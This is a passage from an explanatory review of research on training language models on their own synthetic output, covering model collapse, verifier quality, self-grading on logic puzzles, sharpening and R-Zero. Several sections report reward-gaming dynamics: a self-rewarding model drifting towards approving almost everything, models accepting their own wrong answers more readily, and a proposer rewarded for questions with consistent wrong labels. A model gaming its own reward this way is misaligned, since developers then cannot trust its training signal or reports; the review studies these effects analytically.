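The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Shumailov and colleagues also found that keeping some original data helped. The papers also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term for error that keeps growing, and they note that other researchers use it for at least three other problems, including a loss of variety. When they trained an image generator on faces, accumulating data slowed the rise in error without stopping it. The generated faces also lost details such as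 glasses, so the model met the definition of early collapse.

Even when the error is bounded, more data may not remove it. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) analyses training on a mixture in which a fixed share p is synthetic. With unlimited data, the error still stays above a floor proportional to p² and to the squared mismatch between the real and synthetic data. Cutting the synthetic share from 50% to 10% would lower this floor 25-fold. A two-stage training schedule removes the floor.

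### When nobody can tell which data are synthetic

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, assumed that nobody can tell real data from synthetic data, so a developer cannot schedule the two separately. In each round, a share α of new examples comes from the previous model and the rest are real. The standard approach, empirical risk minimisation, chooses the model with the smallest error on all the data so far, counting every example equally.

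This approach works for estimating an average, but slowly if most of the data are synthetic. The variance of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/t over t rounds as long as the synthetic share, α, is at most one half. When α is 75%, the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so a hundred times as many rounds reduce it only tenfold. If α is high enough, giving extra weight to the clean first round works better.

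For classification, standard training can stall. Suppose one rare kind of example is missing from the first dataset, and the model guesses its label wrongly. Later examples of that kind get the model's wrong label with probability α and the true label otherwise. With standard training, the model learns whichever label is more common. If α is above one half, the wrong labels may stay ahead forever. If α is 75%, there is a 50% chance that they take the lead with the first such example and never lose it. Like the repeated errors in the worked example, this error can persist even though new true labels arrive in every round.

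Amin and colleagues also found an algorithm that avoids this problem. The learner still has the previous model, so it can check what label that model would have given. If the data has a different label, that label must be real. The algorithm learns from these disagreements where the old model is wrong, which brings the error towards zero at a rate of roughly 1/√t for any α below 100%. This relies on every real label being correct and every synthetic one coming from a known model. Text on the web comes from many models and from people who make mistakes, so a disagreement there would be much weaker evidence that a label is real and correct.

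### How good the verifier has to be

The methods so far keep using real data, but a verifier can instead improve the synthetic data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) works out how good the verifier has to be in a simple case. The data are points from two classes, each forming a Gaussian cloud in a high-dimensional space. A generator labels the points and mislabels a share p of them. A verifier, which need not know the true labels, keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled points and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. These are the true-positive and false-positive rates of the worked example. A new linear classifier then trains on the points that remain.

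With unlimited data, the outcome depends on a breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The new classifier matches the best possible one if p is below the breakdown point p*, and gets every label the wrong way round if p is above it. At p*, the verifier keeps equal numbers of right and wrong labels, so (1 − p*)φ = p*ψ. The breakdown point is 50% without a filter, 75% with the verifier in the worked example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and 100% with a perfect verifier. It depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, not on Youden's J.

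The jump from total failure to perfect accuracy depends on the classifier being simple. A simple classifier cannot memorise exceptions, so it learns whatever pattern most of the labels follow. A language model can learn the wrong answers as well as the right ones, as the retrained model in the worked example did. Its accuracy would therefore probably change more gradually. Even for simple classifiers, the change was less abrupt in simulations with limited data. With a weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected points gave better results than training on more.

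#### Eigenvalues

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer trained on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its first choice was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidate answers for each matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was that accurate in only 19.2%. So for about 41% of matrices, the model generated an accurate answer but assigned a higher probability to an inaccurate one.

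They then had the model label up to 10 million new matrices, filtered the results, and trained new models from scratch. Without filtering, the new model was worse than the original even with 50 times as much data. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tried verifiers that accepted every correct answer and some of the wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the original at a p* of about 0.65, where the verifier accepts 54% of wrong answers.

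The paper describes this as close to the theory's prediction, but the match is rough. The theory puts the turning point at the generator's error rate, which was about 0.80. At 0.65, about 32% of the filtered data were correct, compared with 20% before filtering. So filtering had to raise the share of correct data by about 12 percentage points to make up for the loss from retraining.

#### News summaries

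In the second experiment, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. The model then summarised all the articles, and the researchers trained new models on selected summaries. They scored the results by how many words each summary shared with the professional one.

Selecting the summaries closest to the human ones worked best. A model trained on the top eighth did better than one trained on all the human summaries. Selecting the summaries that Llama-2 found most probable also produced a model better than the original. But selection by a fine-tuned Llama-3 worked about as well as random selection, even though Llama-3 wrote better summaries, which shows that a better writer is not always a better verifier of another model's work. An estimate of p* for each method, made before training, predicted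 this order.

A difference between the two tasks may explain why Llama-2 succeeded at selecting its own summaries despite the eigenvalue result. The eigenvalue model chose among answers to the same problem, whereas Llama-2 wrote one summary per article and so chose among articles, most of which it had not seen in training. Feng and colleagues suggest that the new articles supplied information and that the model selected examples that were easy to learn from.

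### How little good labelling is enough

Even a perfect filter leaves no examples for problems that the model never solves. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) examines how much outside help would be needed to supply the missing examples.

Their method resembles boosting, a classic technique for combining many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one. After each classifier, boosting gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, so that the next one concentrates on them. Amin and colleagues reversed the roles. They assumed a strong learner, which reproduces its training data exactly, and weak data. Each round has four steps:

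1. The model answers every problem in a fixed set several times.
2. An exact check keeps the correct answers.
3. Problems with no correct answer go to an outside labeler, such as a person. At least a share β of the labeler's answers are right, but nobody marks which ones.
4. The next model trains on all the data collected so far, with little weight on the labeler's answers.

They proved that the final model answers almost every problem correctly as long as β is above zero. A correct answer from the labeler gives the next model some chance of producing that answer. With enough attempts, the model will produce it, and the check then adds it to the verified data. Each round multiplies the share of unsolved problems by at most 1 − β. With β at 5%, their formula guarantees 99% accuracy after 147 rounds if the model makes about 380 attempts at each of 7,000 problems per round.

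The proof assumes that the check never makes a mistake and that β stays above a fixed minimum as the remaining problems get harder. The second assumption is more doubtful. Amin and colleagues point out that people would answer the easiest problems first, so their success rate on the rest should fall sharply. They argue that an improving model could offset this by giving people nearly correct answers to repair.

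The experiments tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, on GSM8K word problems and on MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks. The self-training runs lasted five rounds.

| Training data | GSM8K, test accuracy | GSM8K, training problems solved within 8 tries | MBPP, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% | 62.6% | 27.4% |
| Human solutions, one round | 36.9% | 74.4% | 25.8% |
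| All of the model's output | 15.3% | 39.3% | 19.4% |
| Correct output only | 37.1% | 72.8% | 32.0% |
| Correct output, plus labels for random problems | 42.0% | 78.3% | 33.4% |
| Correct output, plus labels for failed problems | 44.6% | 84.3% | 32.8% |

Unfiltered training made the model worse, as the work on model collapse predicts. With filtering alone, the model did as well on GSM8K as one trained on human-written solutions, and better on MBPP. Adding labels raised GSM8K accuracy by another 5 points, and concentrating the labels on failed problems added 2.6 more. Focusing on failed problems didn't help on the MBPP test, possibly because MBPP had only 374 training problems.

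The labeler in these experiments was the original Gemma model. In each round it had 56,000 attempts on GSM8K, or 11,968 on MBPP, to divide among the problems it received. For each problem, it returned the correct answers it found, or a wrong one if it found none. The outside information therefore came from the answer key and the software tests, not from a person or a stronger model. Part of the gain from adding labels may come from making more attempts.

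### Repeated rounds with a biased verifier

Few tasks have an exact check. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses linear regression with a verifier that has its own, slightly wrong estimate of the weights and accepts answers consistent with that estimate. Filtering helps at first by removing random error, but over many rounds the model's weights converge to the verifier's estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast the weights converge but not the values they converge to. Unless the verifier's estimate is exactly right, the early gains level off and may reverse. This result generalises the worked example in which the verifier repeats its errors.

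A biased verifier can be useful for a long time if the model starts out much weaker than the verifier. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its digits eventually looked about as good as those of a generator trained on 60,000 real images. The same generator degraded severely when they retrained it without the filter.

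The amount of data used in each round also matters. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) filtered a model's output with a learned reward model. Performance rose and then fell when the amount stayed the same in every round, but usually kept rising when the amount grew. Even with a growing amount, some runs declined after very long training.

### When a stricter check doesn't help

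An exact verifier has no bias of its own, but the strictest setting isn't always best. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) paired a linear model that adds random noise to its predictions with a verifier that accepts any answer within a distance δ of the truth.

Suppose the right answer is 10, the model's answers vary randomly around 12, and the verifier accepts anything from 9.5 to 10.5. If the noise in the answers is around 0.1, the verifier will accept nothing for this question. The accepted data will come from questions the model already answers well, and training on them changes little. If the noise is around 3, some answers will land near 10 by chance, and training on these will correct the model. The best noise level is in between, because with too much noise the verifier rejects most answers and the accepted ones carry more random error.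 For a language model, the noise corresponds roughly to the randomness in its choice of words.

Tightening the check involves a similar trade-off when training updates only some of the model's weights, as developers often do to save computation. The accepted answers become more accurate, but fewer remain to average out errors from the fixed weights, so the model's error first falls and then rises. Sheen and Zhou found the same pattern when they trained a model to predict human ratings of how similar two sentences are, using the actual ratings as the check. Intermediate levels of both strictness and noise gave the best results, although the human ratings were also noisy.

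They also analysed repeated rounds in which training updates all the weights. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and δ is small enough compared with σ, each round multiplies the bound on the squared error left over from the first model by

(2/9) × (δ/σ)⁴

The inherited error therefore shrinks very quickly, leaving only a small sampling error that more data per round can reduce. But if the check is loose compared with the noise, the number of rounds needed to remove a given share of the inherited error grows at least in proportion to (δ/σ)².

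### Harder problems

These results suggest that collapse is avoidable and that a model can keep improving if the check is good enough, or improve for a while if the check is weaker. But they all assume a fixed set or distribution of problems. In the theory of Amin and colleagues' *Escaping Collapse*, training ends with a model that solves nearly every problem in the original set. Improving further would require harder problems, which would change the quantities that the theorems treat as fixed.

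The generator's error rate, p, is higher on harder problems, so these call for a more selective verifier. The guaranteed number of rounds is proportional to 1/β, where β is the labeler's success rate, so a fall in β from 5% to 0.1% would multiply the number of rounds by 50.

Even with an exact verifier, few of the harder problems a developer adds to the pool may reach the training data. In Sheen and Zhou's analysis, when the model's errors are large compared with the noise in its answers, the verifier mostly accepts answers to questions the model already handles well.

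## A model that grades its own answers

When a task has no exact check, the easiest substitute is to have the model grade its own answers. If it misjudges one, there is no outside check to correct the mistake.

### Early attempts

The first tests involved no training. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had four models answer questions, review their answers and answer again. After two reviews, GPT-4's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems had fallen from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama-2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 turned right answers into wrong ones more often than it corrected wrong ones. Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

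A few months later, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) reported in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* that a model could improve by training on its own grades. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them out of five, and the researchers trained it to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest. Over two rounds, the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its grading also improved slightly, from 78.7% to 81.7% agreement with people on which of two answers was better. But its answers more than doubled in length, which may have influenced GPT-4's preferences. The model improved little at mathematics and logic, and Yuan and colleagues expected the gains to level off.

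Later researchers mostly tried to get better judgements. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that almost every new system for revising answers relies on an external signal, such as running code or looking up documents. Other researchers trained the model to judge. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model grade each step of a mathematical solution, because earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on mathematics. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that explicitly training models to check answers made even small ones much better at catching their own errors. Using a larger model is less dependable. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that verification did not consistently improve with model size.

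### A closed loop on logic puzzles

Yuan and colleagues' loop started from human examples and used a separate, fixed model to write the new prompts, so it was not fully closed. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested a stricter version in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, where the only inputs were a model and a set of problems without answers. They compared the results with training on true labels, where a program checked the same model's answers against the solutions.

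The main test used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says of herself and Bob, "At least one of us is a knave." If Ann were a knave, her statement would be false and neither of them could be a knave, which is a contradiction. So Ann is a knight, and Bob must be the knave. The number of possible answers doubles with each added person, from 4 for two people to 256 for eight, but checking an answer only requires going through the statements once.

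The basic method has five steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each puzzle.
2. Given a different instruction, the same model judges each answer 16 times.
3. If at least 60% of the verdicts are "correct", the answer counts as correct. If at least 60% are "incorrect", it counts as wrong. The developer discards the rest.
4. Each pair in the training set combines an accepted and a rejected answer to the same puzzle.
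5. The model trains to prefer the accepted answer.

The last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [change for accepted answer − change for rejected answer])

Each "change" is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original probability. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss falls when the accepted answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

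Qi and colleagues also tried three extensions. In the revision method, the model criticises an answer and rewrites it up to four times. When it rejects one version and accepts the next, those two versions form a pair. The iterative method repeats the basic loop on the same puzzles. The curriculum method trains on puzzles with two or three people and then on those with four or five, while the other methods in the table trained only on the smaller puzzles. All the tests used puzzles with two to eight people.

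| Training of Gemma 3 4B | Rounds | 2–3 people | 4–5 people | 6–8 people | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.0% | 31.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, basic | 1 | 70.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, revision | 1 | 75.8% | 46.4% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, iterative | 3 | 75.2% | 49.6% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, curriculum | 2 | 76.2% | 49.7% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
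| True labels | 1 | 78.4% | 52.6% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| True labels, curriculum | 2 | 84.2% | 60.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues put the gap between self-grading and true labels at about 8 to 13 points, but they compare every method with the 53.3% in the last row, which took two rounds. With the same number of rounds, self-grading achieved 62% of the gain from true labels with the basic method, 72% with revision, and 62% with the curriculum.

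#### Other models

With the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, revision came closer to matching true labels. It raised the model's score from 47.5% to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round with true labels. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger models give better feedback and use it better. But a second round with true labels added almost seven points to the 4-billion-parameter model's score, so more rounds could probably raise the larger model's score above 53.6%.

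Self-grading barely helped the smallest Gemma model, which has 1 billion parameters. It scored 7.8% before training and between 5.6% and 8.4% afterward, depending on the threshold for accepting an answer, while training with true labels raised it to 12.5%. Qwen2.5-7B, from another model family, rose from 17.3% to 19.4% with its own verdicts and to 30.6% with true labels. Self-grading therefore gave it only about a sixth of the gain that true labels did, even though it is larger than the Gemma model in the table.

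In a small test that helps explain the difference between the Gemma models, Qi and colleagues had the verifiers judge 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The last column below is calculated from the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. When a verifier judges one of each and accepts only one, this is the chance that it accepts the right one.

| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's J | Pairs the right way round |
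|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B, before training | 52% | 42% | 0.10 | 60% |
| Gemma 4B, after one round | 62% | 18% | 0.44 | 88% |
| Gemma 1B, before training | 32% | 30% | 0.02 | 52% |
| Gemma 1B, after one round | 36% | 22% | 0.14 | 67% |

The 1-billion-parameter model graded its own answers at close to chance, so its training pairs cancelled out. The 4-billion-parameter model graded only a little better but gained almost ten points. DPO can turn a slight but consistent preference into a large change because it keeps raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

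The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. On another sample of 60 puzzles, the average accuracy of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma's verdicts ranged from 68% to 90% across four prompts. The prompt written specially for these puzzles gave the lowest accuracy.

Revision similarly corrects some answers and spoils others. When the 4-billion-parameter model revised 100 answers once, it corrected 27 wrong ones and spoiled 12 right ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues had found the opposite in GPT-3.5, which spoiled more answers than it corrected. The 1-billion-parameter model corrected about as many answers as it spoiled.

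#### Harder puzzles

One round of training on puzzles with only two or three people also raised accuracy on puzzles with six to eight people from 10.3% to 17.5%.

Adding harder puzzles to the training set made little further difference. A second round of self-grading reached 43.3% with the original small puzzles and 44.8% with puzzles involving four or five people, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs. The same was true when the second round used true labels (53.2% and 53.3%). In this experiment, label quality mattered far more than problem difficulty.

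#### Ordinary benchmarks

The gains were smaller outside the puzzles. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma on 20,000 questions from OpenThoughts3, which includes proofs and science questions whose answers can't be checked automatically. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and by 2.9 points on word problems about tables, but fell by 0.2 points on GSM8K. Doubling the training data to 40,000 examples lowered accuracy on the table problems and the puzzles.

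Qi and colleagues suspect that the model could not judge open-ended solutions reliably, though they could not separate this from the effect of the change in subject matter. Poor judgement is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the model correctly judged 81% to 89% of a sample of MATH solutions, compared with 53% to 60% for the puzzles. The model may also have had less room to improve, since before training it already solved 76% of MATH500 at the first attempt and 94% within 32 attempts.

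### Sharpening

Self-grading adds no information about the problems, so it is not obvious why it should help. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain the benefit as sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's probability on the answers it already rates highly.

A model can rate an answer highly without often producing it, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose it begins with word A 60% of the time and then chooses evenly among ten continuations, so each answer starting with A has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time it begins with word B, which it follows with the same continuation nine times out of ten, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Picking the most likely word at each step leads to an A answer, though the B answer is six times as likely. Finding a model's most likely complete answer is NP-hard in the worst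 case, but calculating the probability of a given answer is easy. A model therefore has a gap between generating and judging even if its only measure of quality is its own probability.

Huang, Block and colleagues call the model's rating of an answer its self-reward. This can be the answer's log-probability, a grade that the model gives when asked, or the share of the model's other attempts that reach the same result. Their theory uses log-probability. With this reward, the ideal result of reinforcement learning is

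new probability of y ∝ (old probability of y)^(1 + 1/β)

where β has the same role as in DPO. If three answers have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one round with β = 1 squares them and rescales, giving 66%, 24% and 11%. Squaring the original probabilities twice gives 87%, 11% and 2%. The order never changes. If the second answer is the right one, training makes the model worse on that problem. The ceiling is the share of problems on which the model's top-rated answer is right.

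#### The coverage condition

A model can only learn its top-rated answer by sampling if that answer comes up. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over problems of 1 / (probability that the model writes its top-rated answer)

A model that writes its top-rated answer 1% of the time on every problem has a C of 100. The average is sensitive to problems where this probability is very low. If the probability is 50% on half the problems and 0.01% on the other half, C is about 5,000.

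They proved that fine-tuning on the best-rated of many samples works with a total number of samples roughly proportional to C. They also proved that, in the worst case, no method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities can avoid this dependence on C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid it, but the proof assumes a mathematical structure that real language models may not have.

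Choosing the most probable of 50 answers beat choosing one at random for every model and task tested. Training on the chosen answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH and 2% on GSM8K, relative to picking the most probable word at each step. Choosing the most probable answer could also make results worse, because short answers tend to be more probable and leave less room for reasoning.

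#### Does sharpening explain the puzzle results?

Qi and colleagues think their results support this theory. Over three rounds of self-grading, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's pass@1 on the puzzles rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while its pass@32 barely changed, from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model seems to have become more likely to give answers it could already produce.

But pass@32 is a weak test on these puzzles because they have so few possible answers. Within 32 attempts, random guessing would solve nearly every puzzle with two or three people, and about 60% of the test set if every puzzle size is equally common. Much of the original 78% may therefore be luck. MATH500 is better evidence because its answers are harder to guess. Pass@32 on MATH500 stayed at about 94% while pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3%.

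A model can write correct answers and still fail to learn from its own verdicts. Training with true labels raised the smallest Gemma's accuracy on the smallest puzzles from 20.9% to 32.6%, so it must have been writing some correct answers. It failed to learn from its own verdicts because they did not identify those answers.

An exact check may not prevent sharpening either. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write small text-editing programs from examples, keeping only programs that an interpreter confirmed were right. In all four training runs, the trained model solved more tasks than the original within 8 attempts but fewer within 64. Song and colleagues found no such loss when they filtered mathematics answers with the true solutions, so the effect may depend on the task or the training method. Strozzi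 also cites a counterexample, ProRL, in which a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks solved problems that the original model never solved.

### A gap that shrinks as the model learns

Sharpening describes where self-training leads. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, model how fast it gets there. They measure ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability of the model's answers, where lower is better. U_s is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer (the solver). U_v is the uncertainty of the answer the model selects from several attempts (the verifier). The gap is G = U_s − U_v, and it drives both to improve:

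dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, k and b describe how strongly the gap drives learning, and α and β are the rates at which the solver and verifier respond (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β, so the solver catches up. If G₀ is the gap at the start, the solution is

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) × e^(−k(α−β)t)

The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, which need not be zero. The solver's uncertainty ends at

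U_s(0) − α/(α−β) × (G₀ − b/k)

If the verifier never improves, β is zero and the solver's gain equals the reduction in the gap. The solver gains twice that amount if the verifier improves half as fast as it does, because the verifier keeps getting better while the solver catches up. A larger starting gap also means a better final model.

Sun and colleagues fitted exponential curves to ten passes of self-training, and for Phi-4-mini the curves explained over 90% of the variation in uncertainty. This fit supports their equations only modestly, because the equations are assumptions borrowed by analogy from physics, and an exponential curve can fit almost any short run of slowing gains. Uncertainty also falls when a model becomes more confident in wrong answers. Because the selection rule favours probable answers, U_v would tend to be lower than U_s even if the model could not tell right answers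 from wrong ones.

The model also predicts that outside help raises the limit and that its timing matters little. Sun and colleagues tested this with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger model. The answers added 1 to 3 points to two small models' accuracy on MATH but did not clearly help on GSM8K, where self-training had already brought both models close to DeepSeek-V3's accuracy. Results differed by about two points at most depending on whether the answers were supplied all early, all late or evenly.

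#### Does the model fit the puzzle results?

The gains in the iterative runs seem to shrink exponentially. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma gained 9.7 points in the first round, 2.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third, with each later gain a little under a third of the one before. If that pattern continued, its score would level off between 44% and 45%, well below the 53.3% reached with two rounds of true labels. Song and colleagues' loops on GSM8K slowed similarly.

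However, the third gain may not be real. It comes from the best of four acceptance thresholds, and with the other three, accuracy fell below the second round's 43.3%.

The verifier's behaviour fits the model less well, because the model assumes that the solver improves faster than the verifier. In the 100-answer test, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma's verdicts went from 55% to 72% correct after one round, while its accuracy at solving puzzles of the same size rose only from 62% to 71%. By that measure the gap widened, so the second round should have brought a larger gain than the first, but it brought a much smaller one.

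One possible reason is that the original model wrote the 100 answers, though Qi and colleagues don't say which version did. In that case, the retrained verifier had become better at spotting the original model's mistakes but may have been no better at spotting the ones it now made itself.

### Why shared weights produce shared errors

The generator and the verifier in a closed loop share the same weights, so a misunderstanding in one is likely to appear in the other. In the puzzle about Ann and Bob, suppose the model reads "at least one of us is a knave" as "exactly one". It may answer that both are knaves. When it checks this answer with the same misreading, it finds two knaves, concludes that Ann lied, and accepts the answer. Asking it to check 16 times doesn't help if it misreads the statement every time. A strict threshold removes answers on which its verdicts vary, but keeps its consistent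 errors. Training on those errors then makes the misreading more common.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a model may be most overconfident when judging the answers it writes most easily. It also describes a danger when training updates both roles at once on the model's own scores. The reward rises whether the answers improve or the verifier becomes more lenient, so the model can drift towards approving almost everything. Qi and colleagues' method is less exposed to this because they fixed the verdicts before each round of training.

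The best direct evidence of shared errors comes from questions about medical images. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had models judge wrong answers from six models, without telling them which model had written each one. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how hard its mistakes were to spot.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found signs of the same problem in difficult mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.

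The loop would no longer be closed if a different model were the verifier, but this would avoid some of these errors, though probably not all. Research cited in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) found that panels of language models also make correlated errors, partly because they are trained in similar ways.

### What latent ability is worth

Self-grading may be worth doing even if it mostly brings out what a model can already do. Most people use the first answer a model gives, so they benefit when pass@1 rises even if pass@32 does not. After the two-round curriculum, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored 44.8% on the puzzles, close to the 47.5% that the 12-billion-parameter model scored without this training. The basic method requires eight answers and 128 verdicts per training puzzle, but the developer generates these only once, and afterwards the model needs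 only one attempt to show the improvement.

Self-grading can also replace some of the true labels. When Qi and colleagues ran one round on the model's own verdicts and a second on true labels, the model reached 53.3%, the same as with true labels in both rounds. Self-grading was less effective in the second round. After a first round with true labels had brought the model to 46.6%, a second round of self-grading raised it to 48.0% at best and lowered it at two of the four thresholds.

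## Invented questions labelled by majority vote

The puzzles and mathematics problems in the previous section came from outside the model. A model that invents its own problems could keep making them harder as it improves, but these problems have no answer key. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model answer each invented question several times and treats its most common answer as correct.

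### How a round works

R-Zero starts with two copies of one base model, a proposer and a solver, and no other data. The main experiments used mathematics questions. Each round has four steps:

1. The proposer writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. Reinforcement learning rewards the proposer for questions on which about half of the answers agree, with a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch.
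2. The proposer, now frozen, writes 8,000 new questions. The solver answers each of them ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label.
3. The developer keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The solver trains on these questions for 15 steps. An answer that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0.

The next round's proposer then has to find questions that divide the improved solver. If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward before the penalty is

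reward = 1 − 2 × |a − 1/2|

A question on which all ten answers agree earns nothing, one with seven matching answers earns 0.6, and one with five earns 1.

Huang, Yu and colleagues chose this target because a solver learns fastest from questions it gets right half the time. But *a* measures agreement among the solver's answers, so the proposer also earns the full reward when the solver gives the same wrong answer half the time.

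### When a vote beats a single answer

Suppose a solver gets a question right 40% of the time. The table shows how often a vote among ten answers picks the right one, with ties broken at random.

| How the solver's answers divide | Single answer right | Vote of ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% right, six different wrong answers at 10% each | 40% | 76% |
| 40% right, one wrong answer at 60% | 40% | 27% |

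The right answer wins if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority. In the first row the mistakes are scattered, so voting nearly doubles accuracy, but in the second row the solver keeps making the same mistake, so voting lowers accuracy. With more votes, accuracy would approach 100% in the first row and zero in the second.

R-Zero's filter would usually keep the question in the second row. About six of the ten answers would agree, which falls within the permitted range and earns the proposer a reward of about 0.8. The solver would then train on a wrong label, which is the answer it already gives most often.

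Harder questions therefore tend to have less reliable labels. When nine of ten answers agree, the label is probably right, but the solver has little left to learn from the question. The solver could learn more from a question on which only four answers agree, but its label is much less reliable.

### Results by round

The benchmark scores in the table come from the *R-Zero* project page, except for the fourth-round score, which comes from the paper along with the label checks. The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks. The researchers checked the labels for the 4-billion-parameter model against answers from GPT-4o and, separately, from Gemini.

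| Stage | Score, Qwen3 4B | Score, Qwen3 8B | Labels right (GPT-4o) | Labels right (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Questions from an untrained proposer | 44.4 | 51.9 | – | – |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 | 79% | 71% |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 | 69% | 56% |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 | 63% | 49% |
| Round 4 | 46.5 | – | – | 42% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and the smaller model lost much of its gain in the fourth. GPT-4o and Gemini also make mistakes, so the exact label accuracy is uncertain, but it fell steeply in both checks.

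The questions got harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's.

In the same test, single answers from the solvers that labelled the three sets of questions were right 48%, 53% and 45% of the time, while their majority votes were right 79%, 69% and 63% of the time. Voting removed about 60% of the errors in the first round but only about a third in each of the next two. Each set had just 200 questions, so the last two rounds are too close to compare.

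#### What caused the decline?

Huang, Yu and colleagues doubt that worsening labels, the obvious explanation, fully account for the decline in performance. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right, while a 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% were. The researchers suggest that training only on self-made data also reduced variety. However, the smaller model declined in the second round, when 53% of its labels were right, which is close to the larger model's 49% and weakens the contrast.

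A model can improve even when half its labels are wrong, because right labels can outweigh a similar number of wrong ones. A right label rewards every correct answer and no wrong ones, so Youden's J for that question is 1. A wrong label rewards only the wrong answers that match it. If, for illustration, 60% of them match, J is −0.6, and the average J stays positive until label accuracy falls below about 38%.

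Variety in the questions improved the results. Removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's final score from 49.1 to 45.8. Removing the filter on agreement instead lowered it to 47.4.

Using two models also helped. When a single model both proposed and solved the questions, only 63% of the first round's labels were right by Gemini's check, compared with 71% with two models, and the score declined from the second round on. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

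The loop can still be useful as preparation for training on human-labelled problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 2.35 points higher when it went through R-Zero first than when it trained on those problems alone.

### Majority votes on problems written by people

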